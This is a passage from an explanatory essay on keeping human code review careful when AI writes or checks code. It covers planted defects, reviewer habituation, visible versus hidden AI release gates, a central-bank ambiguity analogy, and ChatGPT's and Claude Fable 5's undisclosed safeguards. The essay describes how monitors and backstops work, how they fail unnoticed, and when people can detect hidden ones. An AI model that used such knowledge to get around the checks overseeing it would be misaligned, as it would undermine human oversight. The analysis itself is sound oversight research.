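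In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra images among the ordinary ones. Each extra image contained a T, and students were shown where it was after they answered. This raised the share of images with a T from 10% to 25%. In another version, the researchers put 50 extra images in one block halfway through, and half of them contained a T.

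Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images without causing more false alarms. Students also took slightly longer to decide that an image had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8). These results are encouraging because several of the more obvious remedies had failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at.

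However, the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards objects with similar features but did not make them inspect more objects. Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets worked mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. So if a company plants only simple security flaws, its programmers may get better only at spotting those.

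Planted cases also have to look real, like the planted errors in Yin, Su and Li's bonus scheme. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial, which could make the system less effective. Screeners might learn to spot the fakes instead of bombs.

Most of the evidence that planting works comes from students looking for letters. Airports have mainly used fake threats to train and monitor screeners, and real bombs are so rare that it would be hard to measure whether screeners now catch more of them. Separate evidence suggests that planted errors could make people rely less on an AI. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail changes people's behaviour more than a run of good experience with it. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen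 the aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnosis without checking it properly.

A company could tell its programmers that it has planted defects in a few of the AI's changes, which would also let it check whether people are still reading the code. This would take up some of the programmers' time. The company would also need a reliable way to remove every planted defect before release, because a defect that a programmer approves is a real one, unlike a fake bomb that an airport can delete from the screen.

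## What happens to human code review when AI also writes or checks the code

Findings about inspectors, recruiters and radiologists apply only indirectly to the programmer in the example. Researchers have also begun to study programmers, now that AI systems write and review much of their code.

A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, which shows the lines to add or remove and usually explains why. One or more colleagues review it and comment on particular lines. The programmer revises the code until a reviewer approves or rejects it. Merging the pull request makes the change part of the shared code. An AI system can now write the code, review it or do both.

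An automated gate is a check that can stop a change without waiting for a person to decide, unlike an AI reviewer's comment, which programmers can ignore. The most common kind runs a set of tests on every pull request and blocks the merge if one fails. A gate can also come later, between merging and release, like the scan in the example.

### How programmers review code now

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 93% had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had themselves used AI to review code. Most (71%) said they now paid more attention to a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed.

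Developers also had more to read, and 56% found it harder to keep up with pull requests than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Most people who used AI for reviewing thought it improved their reviews, but 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on it too much and done too little reviewing themselves. Developers suggested remedies for the other main problems with AI reviewers, such as missed issues and long-winded comments, but none for overreliance.

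Some companies have reduced human review as AI writes or checks more of their code. One company told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of its pull requests reviewed by a person then fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Newman and colleagues mention a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review, while the Debian software project requires it for every change. Hiding an AI reviewer from programmers would not prevent a company from cutting human review, because the managers who decide which changes need a human reviewer would still know about the AI.

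Authors may also submit more changes when an AI reviews them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after open-source maintainers adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, human authors submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more. People might submit more because they expect quicker answers or expect the AI to catch their mistakes. In either case, some of the effort an AI reviewer saves goes into reviewing the extra changes.

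### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Every change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, while the rest went unnoticed until later. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug to find, and they ranked their comments by how serious the problem was.

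The best model, Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed 47.7% five months earlier, so newer models may well do better still. For every 100 bugs, Opus 5's results work out as follows:

| Who checks | Of the 50 bugs human reviewers caught | Of the 50 bugs they missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| AI, first five comments | 40 | 32 | 72 |
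| AI, first comment only | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Human reviewers and the AI's first five comments | 50 | 32 | 82 |
| Human reviewers and the AI's first comment | 50 | 18 | 68 |

The total of 82 depends on reviewers staying as careful as they were without the AI. If they stopped reading the code and only acted on the AI's first five comments, they would catch 72 bugs, ten fewer. The company would lose about 31% of the AI's benefit but still catch more bugs than without AI.

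Careless reviewing would do more damage if the company used the same AI to gate releases than if the AI only listed comments. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, so a gate that stopped a release for any comment would stop nearly everything. If the gate acted only on the comment the AI ranked as most serious, the gate and careful reviewers would together catch 68 bugs. If the reviewers stopped reading, the gate would catch 42, which is fewer than the reviewers caught without it.

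These figures are only a rough guide. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs because Yang and colleagues built the test that way, and nobody knows the real share. Every change contained a bug, so the test can't show how often a gate would stop a harmless change. On two very large collections of company code, the AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. People were better than AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching the most severe bugs.

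AI reviewers may also have trouble with code that a similar AI wrote. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, one of whom predicted that an AI reviewer would miss a mistake "because it generated it". People must have written many of the changes in Yang and colleagues' test, which date from 2015 to 2026, so the results may overstate how well an AI would check another AI's work.

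An AI reviewer's reliability also depends on its settings. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that looked plausible but were sometimes wrong. When a model did no step-by-step reasoning before answering, it always approved the change. At its low-effort setting, Claude Opus approved 37 wrong changes, six of them without reasoning first. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money could therefore weaken its backstop without its programmers noticing.

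### Do reviewers relax as they get used to AI-written code?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and in the remaining reviews people only left comments. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

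Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general by looking at human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of AI-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for AI-written ones. So general leniency can't explain the rise in approval of AI-written changes. But this compares monthly averages, because only 26 people reviewed enough AI-written code both early and late in the period to be followed individually. We also don't know why approval of human-written changes fell. People may have given the easier work to AI and kept the harder work for themselves.

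Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that they could trust the AI's code, which may have improved because the AI systems received updates during 2025. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approving changes. Or they may have started to approve changes out of habit, without checking them properly.

They favour habit as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that people who had simply learned to trust the AI would still inspect its code as closely as before. But fewer comments are weak evidence of less careful reading, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and people have less to say about a change they approve than about one they send back.

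The approval rate followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, so updates to the AI systems are less likely to be the whole explanation. However, experience could also improve the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 40% of AI-written pull requests, only the developer who had asked the AI to write the code examined it. These developers may have learned to give the AI better instructions. Researchers would need to know how many defects the code contained to separate habit from justified trust, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of this.

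Other evidence, however, suggests that AI-written code still gets substantial human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that people merged more than half of AI-written pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. They warn that such trends can reverse depending on whether the developer who started the AI counts as a reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. More people could be looking at AI-written changes even if regular reviewers look at each one less closely.

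If reviewers became less careful because they had grown used to the AI that wrote the code, hiding a later scan would not have helped. They would have relaxed whether or not they knew about the scan.

### What passing tests do to attention

Projects commonly required changes to pass automated tests long before AI reviewers existed. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis CI, a service that automatically tests each change. After adoption, people discussed pull requests less, though the tests might have been expected to free them to discuss harder questions. The drop was not because people were making fewer updates to the pull requests. The amount of discussion alone can't show whether the tests answered questions that people used to ask each other or people relied on the tests instead of thinking about the code.

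The 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they wanted more than passing tests when reviewing AI-written changes. They wanted other evidence that the code worked and someone who would take responsibility for it. They may act differently in practice.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. In two of the tasks, the AI's code contained a defect that the checks did not catch.

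Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. They spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect, compared with 10.8 on the others. So telling people that a gate is incomplete does not ensure that they find what it misses. But nobody worked without the checks, so we don't know whether passing them made people less careful or the defects were just hard to find.

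### Three ways to arrange the same checks

Suppose a company has one human reviewer and one AI reviewer for each change. It can show the AI's comments first, show them after the human has decided, or use the AI as a silent gate before release. The AI can be equally good in all three cases, but the reviewer knows different things:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer knows before deciding | What the reviewer learns afterwards |
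|---|---|---|
| AI comments first | That an AI has checked the change, and what it found | Nothing more from the AI |
| AI comments after the decision | That an AI will check the change, but not what it will find | Which problems the AI found |
| Silent gate | Nothing about the gate | Nothing, unless a blocked release gives it away |

#### AI comments first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested AI-assisted code review with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. Each developer reviewed up to three small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic. They reviewed one program without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this last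 review themselves but told the developers that an AI had written it. The researchers analysed 24 reviews of each kind.

Developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had pointed out. Their final reviews listed 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 without help, but most of the extra problems were minor. With or without help, they found a median of 50% of the planted problems, which independent developers rated as more serious. ChatGPT's help didn't save them time or make them more confident.

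ChatGPT's own reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had found their usual half of the problems independently of ChatGPT, the two together would have reported about 71%. On that assumption, the whole expected gain disappeared. The real loss may be smaller, because people and AI probably notice many of the same obvious problems. With so few reviews, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

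The experiment used GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. When developers started from the complete list instead, they usually reported all the planted problems, but they took as long as they did working alone. So as AI reviewers improve, showing their comments first should lead to better reviews even if people add little of their own. The danger is that people will miss problems in places the AI doesn't mention. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes earlier research in which seeing another reviewer's comment helped people find more bugs of the same kind but could also distract them from other kinds.

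Showing people more AI output can also increase their work. Meta ran a randomised trial of a tool that suggests code to fix the problems reviewers point out. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, because they felt responsible for checking them too, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). For the next trial, Meta collapsed the suggestions on the reviewer's screen to save time, not to keep people careful, and it didn't need to hide the tool.

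Reviewers can still learn from the AI's comments in this arrangement, but they get less practice at looking for problems themselves. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring than it had before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed. One developer they interviewed complained of now being "just a pass through" between the author and the AI. Debugging suffers less, because the pull request keeps a record of the AI's comments and what people did about them. A programmer investigating a failure months later can see whether anyone raised the problem.

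#### AI comments after the decision

Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. The reviewer knows that an AI will check the change but has to search all of it without hints. This resembles the alert that German radiologists see after calling a suspicious scan normal.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues had ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, review two pull requests each. An AI gave its summary and comments at the start of one review and only answered questions during the other. Participants generally preferred the first version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but one worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and overlooking something else. Some wanted to review the code themselves and then ask the AI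 whether they had missed anything. The study looked at preferences, so it doesn't show which version would catch more bugs.

The best evidence on reviewers' effort comes from outside programming. People searching simulated mammograms did not reduce their effort when they knew a partner would check the same images but couldn't see the partner's verdicts. People who monitored automation with a partner also stayed careful if they expected feedback on their own performance. This suggests that code reviewers would search almost as carefully when an AI also checks the code as they would alone. But nobody seems to have tested this on code, and reviewers who receive the AI's comments every day will soon learn how much it catches.

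Most programmers can also get around the delay by asking an AI assistant to find the bugs before they submit a verdict. Of the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they used AI for reviewing, 79% used it to understand a pull request and guide their review. Unless the company restricts this, withholding its own AI reviewer's comments will not make the human judgement independent. The company could ask reviewers to do their first reading without AI, but they would lose help they value with large changes.

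This arrangement takes longer because the reviewer has to return to the change and may have to send the author a second set of comments. But it is the best of the three for learning. Reviewers can compare their own list of problems with the AI's and see what kinds of bug they tend to miss. The record is also more useful for debugging, because it shows what the person found alone and what the AI added.

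#### A silent gate before release

In the third arrangement, the company hides the gate's existence, verdicts and activation from the reviewer. If the gate finds a serious defect, another AI system repairs the code before release. A reviewer who doesn't suspect that the gate exists has no new reason to check the code less carefully.

Many reviewers will probably suspect that a hidden gate exists. Almost everyone Newman and colleagues surveyed had seen an AI comment on a pull request, so programmers who aren't told about the gate may still assume that some AI is checking the code. Hiding the gate also doesn't remove other reasons for careless reviewing, such as time pressure. In the same survey, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

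Reviewers also learn the least from this arrangement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the AI's code failed the checks in two of the six tasks, and participants could see why. When the task right after a failure contained a defect that passed the checks, they fixed it 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it only once out of 11. These numbers are small, and seeing a failure made no difference overall, but it may make people more careful for a short time. A gate that silently repairs everything removes these reminders.

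Before starting their last three solutions, participants also saw how their first three had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but if a hidden backstop fixes reviewers' mistakes overnight, they have no comparable chance to improve.

Silent repairs make debugging harder too. Customers run code that differs from what the reviewer approved, so a programmer investigating a crash may start with a wrong idea of how the program works. If a repair caused the crash, the programmer won't find that repair in the pull request. The company could keep a separate log of repairs for the engineers who deal with failures, but then more people would know about the gate.

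A company could also announce the gate but hide its verdicts and repairs from reviewers. In the earlier model with embarrassment, this gives reviewers the most reason to relax. A company that announces the gate would probably do better to also tell reviewers what the gate catches.

### The trial that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a trial that varies only whether code reviewers know that an AI gate will check their work later. Tufano and colleagues varied what reviewers saw from the AI, and Yu and colleagues followed people over time without changing what they knew. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) randomly varied whether reviewers learned that AI had helped to write the code, and found that this did not bias their reviews. But that information was about the author and gave reviewers no reason to expect help with checking.

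Such a trial would be simple. Every reviewer would check similar changes with planted defects, and the same gate would run afterwards, but only half of the reviewers would know about the gate. Researchers should count the defects people find rather than rely on review time, because people who checked circuit boards after a robot took as long as people working alone but missed more faults.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If the share of defects that reviewers find fell from 50% to 40%, researchers would need nearly 400 opportunities to find a defect in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. Tufano and colleagues had about 96 per group. The trial should also last for weeks, because reviewers may need time to learn how much the gate catches and decide how far to rely on it.

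## Whether a backstop can stay hidden, and what happens when it fails unseen

Over weeks of work, reviewers can learn how much a known gate catches, and they may also discover that a hidden one exists. A hidden backstop keeps people careful only while they don't suspect it, so a company needs to consider how long the secret will last and what happens once people start to guess.

### How people find out

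A programmer may discover the scan suddenly, after noticing that a release stopped for no stated reason or that customers are running code nobody on the team approved. Other people have to know about the scan, including the engineers who maintain it, the managers who pay for it and whoever investigates crashes. Any of them may mention it to a colleague, and they leave a trail of budgets, logs and design documents.

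Even if they all keep quiet, programmers may notice that their mistakes rarely hurt anyone. Suppose, as in the simple model earlier, that every change contains one serious defect. A programmer misses 20% of these defects and thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden scan is catching half of the misses. Without a scan, about 20 of the next 100 changes should harm customers. If only ten do, the programmer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, to raise the 10% estimate to 81%. After 50 changes, five of them harmful, the estimate would be 41%.

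In practice this would take much longer, because most changes contain no serious defect. The programmer may also credit the good results to something else, such as a better AI. But a team can learn faster by pooling its experience.

People can also learn that hidden backstops exist without learning about any particular one. If news gets out that several software companies secretly scan their releases, programmers at other companies have reason to wonder whether their own employer does too.

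### What suspicion does to care

Suppose a programmer thinks there is a probability q that a hidden scan catches half of the defects they miss. The programmer then expects a scan to catch 0.5q of their misses, and chooses a care level of 0.8(1 − 0.5q).

| Suspicion (q) | Care | Harm where there is a scan | Harm where there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 15% | 30% |
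| 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 60% |

When q is 0.5, harm is 20% at a company with a hidden scan, the same as if it had no scan and nobody suspected one. At a company without a scan, harm is 40%, twice what it would be if nobody suspected one, because its programmers are relying on a safeguard that only other companies have.

Suppose half of all companies have the scan. If they hide it and nobody suspects, harm averages 15% across all companies. If every company says openly whether it has one, harm averages 25%. But if companies hide their scans and programmers correctly guess that half have one, harm averages 30%, which is also higher than if no company had a scan. Programmers who have to guess can't take extra care at the companies that lack a scan. They put in slightly less effort than they would under openness, but the effort saved doesn't make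 up for the extra harm. In this example, hiding leads to less harm than openness only while programmers put the chance that their company has a scan (q) below one third.

Widespread hiding can endanger people who have no backstop. A company that hides its scan has little reason to worry about this, because the extra harm falls partly on other companies' customers. A company without a scan can't easily solve the problem by telling its programmers that it has none, because they know a company with a hidden scan might say the same thing.

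### Keeping banks guessing

Central banks have long tried to stop people from relying on a backstop. When a bank can't borrow anywhere else, the central bank can act as "lender of last resort", and the authorities sometimes also rescue banks that can't pay their debts. This can stop one bank's failure from spreading to others. But banks that count on a rescue may take bigger risks, and their lenders may stop checking whether they are safe.

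"Constructive ambiguity" means leaving banks unsure whether help will come. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued for it before a Senate committee in 1990. In his testimony, reproduced in Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*, he said that troubled institutions, especially large ones, would face better discipline if the authorities did not say what they would do, or how or when. Everyone knew the backstop existed, so the authorities were hiding only its coverage and terms.

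Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, looked for a firmer basis for the policy by comparing the costs and benefits of rescues. A rescue avoids the damage a bank failure does to society. But the prospect of one subsidises banks, because even lenders not covered by deposit insurance expect to get their money back.

If the central bank waits until a bank is failing to decide whether to rescue it, it does whatever seems best at that point, and banks arrange their funding to get the most out of a possible rescue. If it can commit to a policy in advance, the best policy is either to rescue every time or to rescue with some fixed probability. In the basic version of the model, a bank qualifies for rescue only if its uninsured debt is low enough, and even then it can't be sure of help. When a bank's failure would do too much damage, the best policy is always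 to rescue it, which supports the idea that some banks are "too big to fail".

This kind of ambiguity is more like a lottery than a secret, since banks can know the odds of a rescue without knowing whether they will be rescued. Freixas rejects the simpler argument that central banks must keep quiet because banks would exploit an announced policy. He considers it inconsistent with the usual assumption that banks form rational expectations. He also cites a study by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks, 73 of which the authorities rescued. A banker who knew that record could estimate the chance of a rescue at about 70% without any announcement.

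A lottery doesn't necessarily keep people careful, either. If the company in the simple model openly scanned a random half of its changes, harm would be 30%, the same as if it openly scanned all of them. Rationing makes sense in Freixas's model because rescues are expensive, whereas scanning one more change costs little.

### Why the ambiguity wore out

A central bank that plans to rescue failing banks only with some probability may not be able to stick to that plan, because letting a large bank collapse can look unbearable when the time comes. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* starts from this problem. Never rescuing banks is too costly to be credible, and always rescuing them encourages risk. In the paper's model, rescuing with some probability leads a bank to hold more than the minimum capital (which absorbs losses) and liquidity (which meets withdrawals),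 unless holding them is too expensive. But this works only if the central bank can commit to the probability, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had.

Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, thinks ambiguity failed for this reason. In a 2010 speech, he said the policy encouraged financial firms and their creditors to behave as if they had no protection while policymakers "actually were standing ready to act in a crisis", according to ForexLive's *Fannie, Freddie Played Big Role in Causing Financial Crisis*. His later history of the policy, *From the “Lender of Last Resort” to “Too Big to Fail”* (Lacker, 2024), traces the expectation of rescue to the mid-1960s, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began lending to failing banks for long enough to let uninsured creditors withdraw their money. People came to expect this lending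 as the Federal Reserve repeated it.

The expectation then made rescues harder to refuse. Lacker's *Committing to Financial Stability* describes how investors feel protected and policymakers feel compelled to protect them, because refusing would cause a disruptive change in what investors expect. This happened in 2008, when the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March led investors to expect more rescues, but the authorities let Lehman Brothers fail six months later. In the table's terms, suspicion was high and there was no backstop. By 2012, Lacker was calling ambiguity "increasingly hopeless in the face of accumulating instances of intervention", as Beckner reported for ForexLive.

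Lacker persistently criticized rescues, and the crisis had other causes. According to Wrightson, former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker still hoped in April 2009 that some ambiguity could reduce moral hazard. Nobody can observe how much risk banks would have taken if the authorities had announced their policy.

Central banks have since become more open about part of the backstop. Tucker (2023), in *Regimes for Lender of Last Resort Assistance to Illiquid Monetary Institutions*, reports that most of them publish the terms of their lending facilities. Publishing the terms makes a central bank settle difficult questions while conditions are calm, and lets banks know in advance how they can borrow. Emergency help beyond those terms remains uncertain, and few if any countries have said when they would bail out a bank.

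Tucker, who spent more than thirty years as a central banker, would control risk-taking mainly by setting conditions on central bank lending. In *The lender of last resort and modern central banking*, he argues that central banks should say clearly that they will lend freely to sound banks, against good collateral and at higher rates than in normal times, but never to insolvent ones. He warns that if a central bank breaks such a promise in a crisis, people will probably not believe the next one. For programmers, the equivalent of a higher interest rate might be a scan they know about that sends each defect back to the person who approved it, so that relying on the scan creates extra work for that person.

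Secrecy may last longer in software than it did in banking. The rescue of a large bank makes headlines, while a scan can catch defects for years without news coverage. Banks also have departments that study what the authorities are likely to do.

On the other hand, a lender of last resort gains more from openness than a scan does. A scan catches the same defects whether or not anyone has heard of it, but depositors who know that the lender will lend have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. The European Central Bank's 2012 announcement that it could buy unlimited amounts of government bonds worked in this way. Freixas and Parigi (2019) write in *Lender of Last Resort* that the threat to the euro's survival remained real until that programme began.

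### What people don't learn from hidden catches

If a company manages to keep its scan secret, its programmers hear about fewer of their mistakes and can learn less from them. A better scan makes this problem worse. A programmer who misses 20 defects in 100 changes will eventually hear about most of them from customers if there is no scan. If a hidden scan catches half of them, only ten reach customers, and if it catches 90%, only two do. If the company showed its programmers what the scan caught, they could learn from all 20 defects, most of them before they did any harm.

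The mistakes programmers do hear about may also mislead them about their weaknesses. Suppose the scan is good at catching security flaws but often misses errors in price calculations. Programmers will hear about the wrong prices and may conclude that they have no trouble with security. If they then stop looking for security flaws, the scan becomes the only protection against them.

Programmers can therefore become less careful even if they never suspect a scan. Nobody seems to have measured how much people lose when a hidden backstop deprives them of feedback on their mistakes.

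A company could try to pass on the lessons without revealing the scan, perhaps by presenting the catches as the results of an occasional audit. But it would then be lying to its programmers instead of just staying silent, and they might trust it even less if they found out.

### When the backstop is off and nobody notices

A programmer who doesn't know about a scan can't report that it has stopped working, but also isn't relying on it, so its failure does less damage while it lasts. In the simple model, harm rises from 10% to 20% when a hidden 50% scan fails. It rises from 30% to 60% when a known one fails unnoticed, because programmers still read with a care level of only 0.4.

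The difference is larger with a 90% scan. When the scan fails, harm rises to 20% if the scan was hidden and to 92% if people knew about it. But a hidden scan's failure may last much longer, because people who expect alerts from a scan are more likely to notice when they stop. A hidden 90% scan that is off more than 40% of the time leads to more harm than a known one that always works.

Even a system that everyone knows about can fail without people noticing at first. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, which until then had only reviewed calls that players challenged. In a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone switched off part of the system by mistake, and no one noticed for three points, according to *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025).

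In that time Hawk-Eye missed three calls. The chair umpire made two of them himself, although nobody had told him the system was off, according to a tournament statement quoted by Sky Sports (2025). He did not call the third, a shot by Kartal that clearly landed out, and instead stopped the match and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova had been one point from winning the game and went on to lose it, though she won the match.

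Fendrich reports that two other officials should have told the umpire about the problem. It was hard to spot because Hawk-Eye makes no call when a ball is in, so a system that is off looks the same as one that is working. Two days later, in another match, Hawk-Eye made a mistake that was much harder to overlook when it wrongly called a ball out mid-rally, according to RNZ (2025).

By this point, Hawk-Eye made the first call and the umpire was there to catch its errors, so Hawk-Eye was no longer a backstop. Feng Li (2025), a professor at Bayes Business School in London, notes that players seemed to have no formal way to challenge it. The incident shows that people can know a safeguard exists without knowing whether it is on. This was one incident with a known system, so we can't infer from it how often hidden backstops fail or how long their failures last.

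Knowing about Hawk-Eye still helped the umpire. He expected a call, and when none came he stopped the match within one game. If Hawk-Eye had been a secret check, nobody on court would have wondered why it made no call. But a tournament that kept it secret would also have had to keep its line judges, who would probably have called the ball out.

Wimbledon responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking manually. A software company could protect a hidden scan in the same way, and could test it every day with a few code changes that contain known defects. Its programmers wouldn't need to know about either precaution. But the few people who do know would have to keep running the tests and acting on the results, and if they left or lost interest, nobody else would know to check whether the scan still worked.

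## When AI companies hid safeguards from their users

A company that hides a scan from its own programmers has no reason to publicise it, so the public evidence on hidden safeguards comes mostly from public AI products. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some ChatGPT messages to a different model without showing users when it did so. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened its answers on certain topics without telling users. Both safeguards acted before the AI answered, whereas a backstop in the strict sense acts after someone has missed an error. But they still show how people react when they can't tell whether a safeguard has acted.

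### ChatGPT changes models mid-conversation

ChatGPT users could choose which model answered them, and some were attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then restored the older model after users objected, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Users who had just got their favourite model back were likely to notice if another one answered instead.

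OpenAI did give some notice. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, it wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take more time to think before they answer, and OpenAI explained that they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate. The post gave no starting date and didn't mention whether users would see the switch.

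Users noticed the switching about 25 days later. A hostile account by one of them, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September and describes messages as "silently intercepted". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. He said it could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that those topics covered more than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's original post.

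OpenAI had announced the plan but not the start of testing, and users could find out about a particular switch only if they already suspected it. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were furious. They couldn't turn the switching off, and one complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Nield compared their position to watching TV with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

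It is hard to know how widely people shared this anger. Wu collected 61,846 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that the dispute was about much more than access to the model, including how it behaved and how OpenAI managed it. But these posts came from people who felt strongly about one model, so they can't show how most users felt or how many would have accepted a switch that came with a notice.

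OpenAI kept the system. In early October, it began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant for quicker answers and said again that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*.

The switch may well have helped some people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports that clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o in difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer about problems such as psychosis. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, and did not compare users whose messages it had switched with users whose messages it had not.

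The system must also have switched many conversations unnecessarily. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of such rare cases. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about 90 correctly and 1,000 wrongly in a million messages, so more than nine in ten switches would be mistakes. The real figure could be very different, because the system covered many other topics. A mistaken switch does limited damage, since the user still gets an answer, but a user who doesn't see the switch can't report it and may conclude that the chosen model has got worse.

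### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that look for particular kinds of request. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

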